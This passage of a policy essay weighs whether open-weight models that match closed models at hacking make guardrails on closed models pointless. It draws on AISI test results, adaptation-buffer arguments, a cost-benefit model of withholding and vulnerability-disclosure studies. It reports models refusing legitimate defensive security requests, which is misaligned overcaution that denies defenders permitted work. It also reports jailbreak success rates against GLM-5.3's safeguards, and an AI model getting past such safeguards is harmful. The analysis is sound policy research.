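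Kimi K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting any of this, so it was limited by skill. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain why Kimi K3 matched leading models on ordinary tests but not at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. If this explanation is right, the guardrails on a hosted model help keep a capability from becoming available elsewhere, and removing them would make a substitute available sooner.

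By November the position had changed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the new downloadable model with Anthropic's restricted one on three new ranges:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; reached step 20 of 23 on average | Completed 2 of 10; reached step 19 on average |
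| Doing Life Advanced: a harder version; the model starts outside, with no password | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy: a network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. The test therefore compares the two models' skill. The practical difference for a criminal is much larger than the difference in skill, because most criminals cannot get Mythos 5 at all, and Kimi K3.1 Pro will help them without any tampering.

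Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally good. A model that succeeds on half its attempts would still succeed three or fewer times in about 17% of ten-attempt tests. Faisal reports that this is why AISI could not rule out modest differences.

The ranges were also easier than many real networks. They had no human or automated defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts and no cloud services, and AISI had built a route to success into both versions of Doing Life. AISI says that success on either range does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

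The finding is therefore only that a downloadable model can now attack a small, undefended network about as well as Mythos 5 can. AISI did not test exploit-writing, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had cut hacking data before it released the new weights. The result also does not cover the newest closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both broken into Zero Energy, which Kimi K3.1 Pro could not do. Someone who argued in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro made OpenAI's guardrails pointless would be comparing it with the wrong model.

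### Who can run the substitute

Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost AISI about $42, but an attacker also has to pay for failures. If a failed run costs the same as a successful one, ten runs cost $420. That buys three successes on Doing Life, at $140 each, or one on the advanced version, at $420. Either sum is trivial to a criminal group and affordable for many individuals.

AISI paid those prices to use the model through an API. Running it privately, where no host can see how it is used, is much harder. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as having about three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and gives 2.8 trillion for its predecessor. Even at half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. A well-funded group can rent suitable servers, but a teenager probably has to go through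 a host.

Attackers also still need some skill to set up an attack. AISI's researchers connected the models to a standard set of hacking tools and, for the first range, gave them a starting point inside the network. A real attacker has to arrange both. The model then works alone, so the attacker doesn't need the skill to carry out the attack.

Williams and colleagues doubted that misusers would always know about a substitute, and download figures partly support this. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had at the same point. But download counts exclude people who use a model through a hosting service, and a determined attacker needs only one copy.

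Kimi K3.1 Pro can probably replace Mythos 5 for an organised criminal group that wants to attack small, poorly monitored networks, but probably not for someone who would only type a request into a familiar chatbot.

### Adaptation buffers

A finding that no substitute exists may be out of date within months. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes using those months as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

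Her argument starts from the observation that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can track the few companies able to train the best models, but it can't track everyone who might run a model that helps a novice attack a power grid, because that group keeps growing.

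Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. She concludes that permanent restrictions on a fixed AI capability would be intrusive and ineffective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued earlier that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build it.

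Even so, Toner does not favour immediate release. She thinks the current delay between closed models and open equivalents is valuable, and supports limited efforts to lengthen it. The other way to gain time to prepare is to see a capability coming sooner, for instance by testing how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

Suppose researchers forecast a new hacking ability in January, a closed model has it in April, and an open-weight model has it in September. The lag between the two models is five months, but the buffer between the forecast and the open-weight model is eight. A hospital that needs six months to replace its old software will finish in July if it acts on the forecast. If it waits for the closed model, it will finish in October, a month too late.

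Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new AI abilities into common security software before attackers have them, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

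One objection is that a buffer protects people only if someone uses it. If hospitals and software companies do nothing, the guardrail that maintains the buffer inconveniences honest users for several months and the attacks still happen.

Defenders used some of the time after April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable open-weight models arrived. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In Lee's Firefox test, the developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them in an update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to find the flaws, then attacked browsers that did not yet have them.

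The buffer may also be shorter than people expect. Within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 could complete The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5, so it could still put guardrails on the model, but defenders could no longer rely on Anthropic alone to control access to the capability. Toner accepts that a buffer may prove too short or the necessary changes too difficult. She also warns that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

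Lambert doubts that the buffer mattered so much in this case. In autumn 2026 he argued that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, that little had visibly changed more than a month later, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. After a wave of serious software flaws emerged in October, he largely kept this view but admitted he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might understate the expense and turbulence for the software industry.

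His comparison leaves out the months defenders spent using Mythos Preview to find flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. The calm that followed GLM-5.3's arrival therefore cannot show what would have happened in April, before defenders had done that work.

Another buffer period has already begun, and it will last until open-weight models match the abilities of today's best closed ones. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects this to happen in 2027. Those closed models include the two that broke into Zero Energy. So organisations whose networks have no known weaknesses may have only months to prepare, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro could probably not break into them.

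## How to estimate what a guardrail still prevents

A company can test GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro to see what a substitute for its own model can do. To estimate how much harm a guardrail still prevents, it also has to work out who lacks a substitute and whether attackers or defenders would gain more from its own model.

Scientists face a similar problem with dangerous research, because a published paper reaches attackers and defenders alike. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that decide which side a publication helps more. Two of them concern the attackers:

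- Would they get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other?
- Could they use it? A paper helps only attackers who read it, understand it and can supply whatever it leaves out.

Both questions apply to defenders too, along with three more:

- How many more people would work on a defence?
- Does a good defence exist?
- How hard would it be to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

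It matters how easily a defence spreads. A 2003 paper on locks explained how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners could protect themselves by giving up master keys, but someone had to change the locks in every building. Nuclear engineering is a worse case, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

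Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to defend against than software flaws, which a company can usually repair with an update. They mention criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. No update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would help misuse more than it would prevent it. This reasoning applies more to voice fraud than to hacking models, which mostly attack repairable flaws. A company may therefore have better grounds for relaxing a guardrail on finding software flaws than one on copying voices, even if substitutes for both are equally common.

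### Who gains most from a release

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state hacking agency may be above this zone, because it can do the research without help, and someone who cannot follow the paper is below it.

An AI model that carries out an attack on its own lets people with much less skill mount one. This makes it risky to judge a guardrail by its effect on expert attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors" and advise considering all potential wrongdoers together.

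Attackers differ in more than skill. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to write down which attackers they are considering before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. Otherwise two companies can test the same guardrail and disagree only because one imagined a student with one afternoon and the other imagined a gang with six months and a rented server.

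Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would disregard the common argument that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing or because similar work is already in print. If ten laboratories each publish because the other nine will, all ten have published something that perhaps none of them would have released alone.

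This advice conflicts with the idea of marginal risk, which takes into account whatever is already available. Distinguishing substitutes that already exist from those that are only expected can partly resolve the conflict. GLM-5.3 is already on people's computers and no American company's decision will remove it, so an estimate that ignored it would be wrong. A competitor's unreleased model is different because the competitor may be waiting to see what others do before releasing it.

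### Three groups and how long they wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns some of these factors into a calculation that compares keeping a model under the developer's control with releasing its weights. It follows three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers and defenders. The defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain software and protect networks, rather than a few selected security companies.

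Each group has a rate, written λ (lambda), at which its members find an adequate substitute while the model is restricted. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long the person has already looked. The average wait is then 1 divided by λ, or about 1.05 years at a rate of 0.95 a year.

The chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If the model would give that person an amount of useful capability q, an immediate release adds, on average, this much to what they have at time t:

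q × e^(−λt)

The release adds the model's full value for people who would still lack a substitute, and nothing for people who would have found one. In the table, q is 1 for everyone, and the rates are Commey's baseline rates.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
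| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic misusers (λ near 0) | Very long | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Opportunistic misusers gain the most from the release, because they would not have looked for a substitute. Defenders gain less than they do but more than sophisticated adversaries, which supports release. After three years, the release has added almost nothing for sophisticated adversaries, so people who call guardrails pointless are nearly right about that group, which is usually the one they have in mind.

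Restriction can give sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders. Commey adds up the time each group has the capability while the model is restricted, giving later years less weight. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as harm today. On this measure, sophisticated adversaries have the capability for 73% of the time and defenders for 67%. Adversaries have the advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

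Adversaries may not always find substitutes faster than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, so releasing the model after a year adds a benefit of 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders. Even when adversaries are faster, they may gain more from release because the model is more useful for attack than for defence. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, release after a year adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

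Harm can't be estimated from these figures alone, because it also requires knowing how many people are in each group and what they would do. A thousand opportunistic misusers with a capability of 1 each might do less damage than one criminal group with a capability of 0.39, or they might do much more.

### When release beats control

The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes for a model, the less its developer achieves by withholding it from them. Commey shows that, in a simplified version of the calculation, there can be a threshold rate above which broad release becomes better for society than developer control.

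The threshold depends on everything else in the comparison, especially opportunistic misuse. The next table uses the baseline values for open weights released with guardrails, and assumes that a unit of capability lets an adversary do as much harm as it lets a defender prevent.

| Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse | Release beats control if sophisticated adversaries would wait, on average, less than |
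|---|---|
| Baseline (0.62) | 2.6 years |
| Twice the baseline | 1.1 years |
| Three times the baseline | 3.4 months |
| Four times the baseline | No wait is short enough |

With the baseline wait of 1.05 years, release is better than control in the first row, barely better in the second and worse in the third. The fourth row has no threshold. Control would be better there even if every sophisticated adversary already had a perfect substitute, because it would prevent so much misuse by everyone else.

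The threshold can also disappear if open weights have large enough benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy, lower prices and independence from one supplier. In Commey's baseline, the yearly benefits of guarded open weights are 0.34. If they were above about 0.92, release would be the better choice even if adversaries never found a substitute.

Defenders can lower the threshold by making good use of a release. Many maintainers working on different programs may find problems that one central team would miss, and Commey includes this as a bonus that grows with the number of defenders reached. The bonus favours release if it reaches enough additional defenders to outweigh the work that guardrails obstruct. The baseline values meet this condition easily, but only because Commey assumes open weights reach more than five times as many defenders as controlled access does.

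### A rule for keeping guardrails that people can remove

Guardrails on downloadable weights may still be worth including, because many opportunistic misusers will not bother to remove them. Commey compares two releases of the same weights, one with default guardrails and one with minimal restrictions, to derive a rule for when guardrails are worth including.

Sophisticated adversaries get the full capability either way, so the harm they do is the same in both releases and cancels out. With guardrails, society avoids some opportunistic misuse but loses some defensive work and some everyday usefulness. Subtracting the welfare of the unguarded release from that of the guarded one leaves:

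value of keeping the guardrails = (δm − βfd + b₁ − b₀) ÷ ρ + (I₀ − I₁)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Share of opportunistic misuse that the guardrails deter | 0.62 |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without guardrails | 0.62 |
| β | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive capability | Set to 1 here |
| f | Share of defensive capability lost to the guardrails | 0.13 |
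| d | Defensive capability without guardrails | 1.50 |
| b₁, b₀ | Other yearly benefits with and without guardrails | 0.34, 0.40 |
| ρ | Discount rate | 0.35 |
| I₁, I₀ | One-time cost of a release that nobody can recall, with and without guardrails | 0.38, 0.52 |

Each year, the guardrails prevent 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.384, in harm from misuse. They also cause a loss of 0.13 × 1.50, or 0.195, for defenders and 0.06 for other users, which leaves a net yearly gain of about 0.129. Dividing that gain by the discount rate gives a total of 0.37 over all years. The unguarded release also has a one-time loss that is 0.14 higher, so keeping the guardrails is better by about 0.51.

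These units don't convert to money or lives, so the sign of the 0.51 matters more than its size. A more useful question is how wrong each baseline value would have to be, with the others unchanged, before removing the guardrails became the better choice.

| Quantity | Baseline | Removal becomes better when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse | 0.62 | Below about 0.33 |
| Share of that misuse deterred | 62% | Below about 33% |
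| Share of defensive capability lost | 13% | Above about 25% |

On these figures, guardrails that fail against every expert and a third of the amateurs would still be worth keeping, unless they reduced defenders' capability by a third.

The rule is for open-weight models, so a company that hosts its model would have to adapt it. A host can restore a filter after removing it, so the difference in one-time costs largely disappears. Without that difference, removal breaks even when opportunistic misuse causes harm of about 0.41 a year instead of 0.33, which makes removal somewhat easier to justify. However, outsiders cannot simply delete a host's filter, so it may also stop some sophisticated adversaries, which the rule doesn't count.

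### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Commey chose the values in these calculations to illustrate how the parts fit together and did not estimate them from data. To see how much the values matter, Commey used a fuller version of the calculation to compare four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. In this version, a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm.

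| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default guardrails | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with guardrails | 31.3% |
| Access controlled by the developer | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These figures are shares of the combinations that Commey chose to try, not probabilities, so they depend on the range chosen for each input. Developer control is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The share for minimal restrictions rises from 0.5% to 10.6%. Open weights with guardrails are best more often than any other option in every case, but with the widest ranges they lead developer control by about one percentage point.

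How often control wins also depends on the individual inputs.

| Input | Control is best when the input is in its lowest quarter | Control is best when it is in its highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a rare disaster under controlled access, such as a break-in at the developer | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| How fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, compared with defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |

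The argument from wide availability is mostly about the last row. In these combinations, that factor makes less difference than the amount of opportunistic misuse, which people seldom mention when they point to a rival's model. Commey did not vary the discount rate or the number of defenders each policy reaches, so the true uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest.

The comparison also omits the policy that many critics of guardrails want, a hosted model that is still monitored but no longer refuses requests. The 6.8% for minimal restrictions is therefore weak evidence on whether OpenAI or Anthropic should relax a filter.

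Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries and defenders take to find a substitute, how much harm comes from attackers who need an easy public release to act, and how often guardrails block legitimate defensive work. The lag between closed and open-weight models does not measure how long finding a substitute takes, because a model's weights may be public for a year before a small hospital can run it.

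*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a different mathematical model, which avoids some of these assumptions but makes others. It treats the timing of a release as a contest between an attacker and a defender who can each see everything the other does. Real defenders cannot watch an attacker's progress, so the model makes them look stronger than they are. The paper also points out that a laboratory bears a private cost when it delays a release, so the laboratory may give defenders less time than is best for society.

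Commey also sees a bias in the opposite direction. A company that earns subscription revenue from a model it controls may call a restriction a safety measure when it mainly protects that revenue. A company that hopes to set an industry standard may instead release too much and leave others to bear the harm. In either case, someone without a stake in the answer needs to check the company's estimate of what a guardrail prevents.

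### When an adversary already has a substitute

The availability argument looks strongest if the most dangerous adversary already has an equivalent model. Suppose a foreign state does. Withholding a model no longer affects what that state can do, but it may still deprive defenders of a tool. Commey shows that release with guardrails is then better if:

extra benefits + extra defence − extra opportunistic misuse > ρ × the one-time cost of release

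The comparison leaves out the state's own attacks because they happen either way. With the baseline values, release adds 0.26 a year in benefits and 0.21 in misuse, and its one-time cost is equivalent to 0.13 a year. Release is therefore the better choice if improved defence prevents at least 0.08 a year in harm. If opportunistic misuse were twice as high, improved defence would have to prevent about 0.29.

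When a hostile state already has a perfect substitute, only one reason for keeping the guardrail disappears. The decision then depends on whether, without the guardrail, defenders would prevent more harm than opportunists would add.

GLM-5.3 puts many more people in that state's position. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this comparison. If the finding is right, Claude's guardrails do little to stop a GLM-5.3 user from building an exploit that GLM-5.3 can build, though they still block access to whatever Claude can do better.

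GLM-5.3's guardrails may deter more than 36% of misuse even with a bypass rate of 64% or more, because the tests count only bypass attempts. The tests leave out people who give up after the first refusal, and removable guardrails are most likely to stop those people.

### What opportunistic misusers do with AI

Since so much depends on opportunistic misuse, it would help to know how opportunists use AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the best evidence, drawn from a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Low-skilled users gained little from AI coding tools because they could already use attack scripts written by others. Skilled users gained more, mostly by checking errors and writing ordinary code. AI had its largest effects on activities criminals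 had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

The study found encouraging evidence that guardrails were helping to stop new kinds of harm from spreading. It also found that most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products rather than tools built for crime. This suggests that many of them do not switch to the least guarded model they could find, so guardrails on popular chatbots could still affect them even when less guarded models are widely available.

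But the low uptake has another explanation, which makes guardrails look less important. If an amateur gains little from AI compared with a ready-made script, q is small for that group. Release would still add nearly all of q, as in the table above, but that would be a small increase. Hughes and colleagues also think that people exaggerate the role of jailbroken chatbots in teaching hacking, because newcomers to cybercrime value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

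Both explanations may be out of date for hacking. The study appeared in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A model that can attack a small network unaided is much more useful to an amateur than a coding assistant whose code the amateur has to fix. The study also left out state hackers and serious organised crime, so it provides little evidence about sophisticated adversaries.

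Saxe (2026) observes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers have not transformed their methods, even though tools for AI-written deception have been widely available for a few years. Saxe adds that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, so it gains little from AI, while defenders have strong reasons to adopt it quickly. It is plausible that elite teams gain little, but many attackers are less capable and could gain a good deal if AI brought them closer to that level.

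### What refusals cost defenders

The harm a guardrail prevents has to be weighed against the honest work it prevents. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured refusals with 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

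The models were especially likely to refuse some of the most important work, including 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts without them. Defenders can hardly avoid such words because they have to describe the attack they want to stop.

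Students were more likely to be refused when they explained themselves. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were defenders or had permission, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such claims. When the researchers removed the claims from the first group of prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models had probably learned to associate these claims with trickery because attackers often make them. Safety does not require this defect, since a developer can check a user's identity separately instead of relying on what the user types.

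Commey's baseline puts the loss to defenders at 13%, close to the overall refusal rate, but the two figures measure different things. Campbell and colleagues counted vague or partial answers as refusals, and a student who got one could often rephrase the question, so the loss of useful work could be well below 12.2%. During a live attack it could be higher, because a defender has no time to rephrase and an automated defence system may not be able to. For malware analysis, the refusal rate was above 25%, the level of loss at which removal becomes the better choice under the rule above. A company could therefore relax the guardrail for malware analysis alone.

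The models are also two years old, and newer guardrails may fail on different requests. The 2024 models refused none of the requests to analyse logs, but commercial models refused to do this for Hugging Face in 2026. Newer hosted models often have separate filters, which may react to the attack commands in a real log.

### Defenders who move to open models

Some security researchers have switched tools in response to refusals. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, describes inconsistent answers and limits that change almost daily, even in programmes meant for approved researchers. He says this pushes serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). A researcher at a smartphone component maker told the site that, outside Anthropic's approved-user programme, the tools become almost useless once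 they detect security work.

Defensive security work is hard to separate from an attack, so a guardrail that blocks every exploit also blocks some repairs. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says that asking a model to exploit a bug can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing.

Some defenders use open models mainly to keep their data private, not to avoid guardrails. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, also dislikes the approval programmes, but his team looks for flaws with local models mainly to keep its discoveries off other companies' computers. Hugging Face found the same advantage when it used GLM-5.2, because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed on its own systems. Removing refusals from hosted models would not bring these users back, so an estimate that blames guardrails for every defender's use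 of an open model would exaggerate the harm guardrails do.

For the rest, the harm is real, and it affects defenders and attackers unequally. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes the lost time as a penalty that falls only on defenders, and says that state-sponsored groups banned from commercial models moved to ones they could run themselves. It gives no figures for either claim, but it usefully advises defenders to record how often their models refuse legitimate work. If many organisations published such records, developers could estimate f much better.

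Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue wants all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, also quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird. He agrees that guardrails are giving Chinese models an opening, but wants American companies to vary access by user instead of abandoning safety.

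Saxe would make strong hacking abilities widely available in closed models and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response. He argues that attackers are unlikely to depend on such models because dedicated teams would watch and block them. If he is right, monitoring already prevents much of the misuse that people think refusals prevent, and a company could drop many refusals with little increase in misuse. But monitoring deters only people who expect to be watched, and a careless amateur may not expect it. It may also catch that amateur only after the model has supplied a working exploit.

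## Evidence from software flaws: does publication add attacks or bring them forward?

Commey's calculation depends on how many attackers would act only after an easy public release, and nobody has measured that for AI. The closest evidence comes from computer security, where people have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws. Researchers have records of when each flaw became public and of the attacks on it.

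Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability. One might let a stranger read a hospital's files. A patch is the developer's repair, which users have to install. A shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw a number.

A person who finds a software flaw can tell everyone at once, which is called full disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to prepare a patch. Stewart and Cross (2013) describe the arguments for and against full disclosure. Supporters argue that users can protect themselves immediately and that developers can no longer dismiss the problem as hypothetical. Opponents argue that publishing a flaw before a patch exists gives attackers useful information and leads to more attacks.

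Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) add in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* that some attackers may already have found the flaw themselves, which is an older form of the availability argument.

Publishing a flaw shows the developer exactly what to repair, whereas removing an AI guardrail does not. An unguarded hacking model helps attackers find flaws without revealing them to developers, although defenders can use the same model to search. If publication adds attacks even though it helps defenders fix the problem, removing a guardrail could easily be worse.

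### Why publication could raise or lower attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, start with an attacker who wants to make money. In a slightly simplified form, an attack is worthwhile when:

κ × [ρ × n × (1 − θ) − c] > C

Here κ (kappa) is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, ρ (rho) is the gain from each success, n is the share of computers that have the flaw, and θ (theta) is the share of those computers that users have patched. Each attack costs c, and getting a working exploit costs C.

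Publishing a flaw increases attacks by making an exploit easier to get and alerting more attackers, but it also reduces them by leading users to install patches or take other precautions. Arora and colleagues conclude that theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

The formula also shows why cheap exploits matter. Suppose an attacker can try to break into 1,000 computers at $1 each, 20% of them have the flaw, and each break-in is worth $50.

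| Cost of getting an exploit | The attack stops being profitable once users have patched |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 40% of the flawed computers |
| $1,000 | 80% |
| Nothing | 90% |

In this example, an attacker whose cost fell from $5,000 to $1,000 would keep attacking until twice as many users had installed the patch. Each exploit in Lee's Firefox test cost roughly $1,000.

### What decoy computers recorded

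Arora and colleagues measured the effect with 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328.

The study compared secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and patched flaws. Two of its methods gave these changes in attacks per computer per day:

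| Method | After publishing a secret flaw | After patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes in average attacks between the groups | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Comparing each flaw with itself over time | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |

Both methods link publication to more attacks, but their results for patches differ. A third method, which also accounted for the time since each event, found that attacks jumped at publication and then declined, and that patching a known flaw greatly reduced them. But it predicted dozens of attacks per computer per day for a typical published flaw, while the honeypots recorded an average of less than one, so the direction of its results is more believable than their size.

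Patches seem to help attackers as well as users, because an attacker can compare the old and new software to see what changed. When developers published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without a patch.

Some of the jump in attacks after publication may reflect attackers switching from older flaws rather than added harm. The study counted attacks for each flaw separately, so if an attacker dropped an old flaw to try a new one, the count for the new flaw would rise even if the attacker made no more attacks overall. The honeypots also recorded attempts rather than damage, and they could not detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

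Serious flaws may attract both publicity and attacks, which would make publication look more harmful than it is. Comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after publication deals with this problem, since a flaw's seriousness mostly stays the same. But the comparison could still mislead if attacks lead to publication. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly as their publication date approached, as one would expect if defenders sometimes noticed the attacks and then announced the flaw. The estimate also rests on few cases, because only about 33 of the flaws became public during the study.

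Some attackers did not need a flaw to be published before they could use it. The researchers recorded 153 cases of attackers using a particular flaw in a particular period, and in 37 of them the flaw was still secret. The rise in attacks after publication came from people who had not been using the flaw before, much like the opportunistic misusers in Commey's calculation.

### Sooner and more widespread, but not more numerous

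*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used data from working businesses rather than honeypots, which are decoys. The data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious network traffic, at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. The study compared flaws that finders had disclosed fully with those they had first reported privately. An earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), also used alerts from 960 clients of a security company, so the two studies are probably not independent.

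| Effect of full or immediate disclosure | 2013 analysis | 2015 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Attacks spread with less delay | Attacks spread faster and ended sooner |
| Spread | Slightly more targets attacked | More targets attacked |
| Total volume | Slightly lower | Unchanged |

This is good evidence that full disclosure mostly brings attacks forward rather than adding to their total volume. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attacks end early because full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures. When a flaw stops working, attackers move on to others, so some of the harm a patch prevents may reappear elsewhere.

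But the same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on computers that all had the flaw at first. If users have patched 20% of the computers by then, 800 attempts reach an unpatched one, compared with 400 if users have patched 60%. A thousand alerts may also reflect more damage if they are spread over 120 firms rather than 100, because the first break-in at a firm usually does more harm than the tenth attempt.

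The comparison has two weaknesses. First, finders choose how to disclose a flaw, and they may be more likely to publish at once when attackers are already using it or the developer has ignored their report. The flaws in the two groups would then differ from the start. Second, an intrusion detection system can raise an alert only once it has a rule for recognizing the attack. If security companies write these rules sooner for fully disclosed flaws, attacks on those flaws will seem to begin sooner even when they do not.

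Both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the study provides little evidence about keeping a flaw secret for good. Its comparison is closer to the choice between releasing a model now and releasing it after defenders have had time to prepare. Ransbotham and Mitra themselves warn that faster attacks do not prove limited disclosure is better. According to an attendee's notes on rud.is, a speaker presenting the earlier analysis in 2011 said the data did not support immediate disclosure of every flaw.

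### Faster patches and earlier access for defenders

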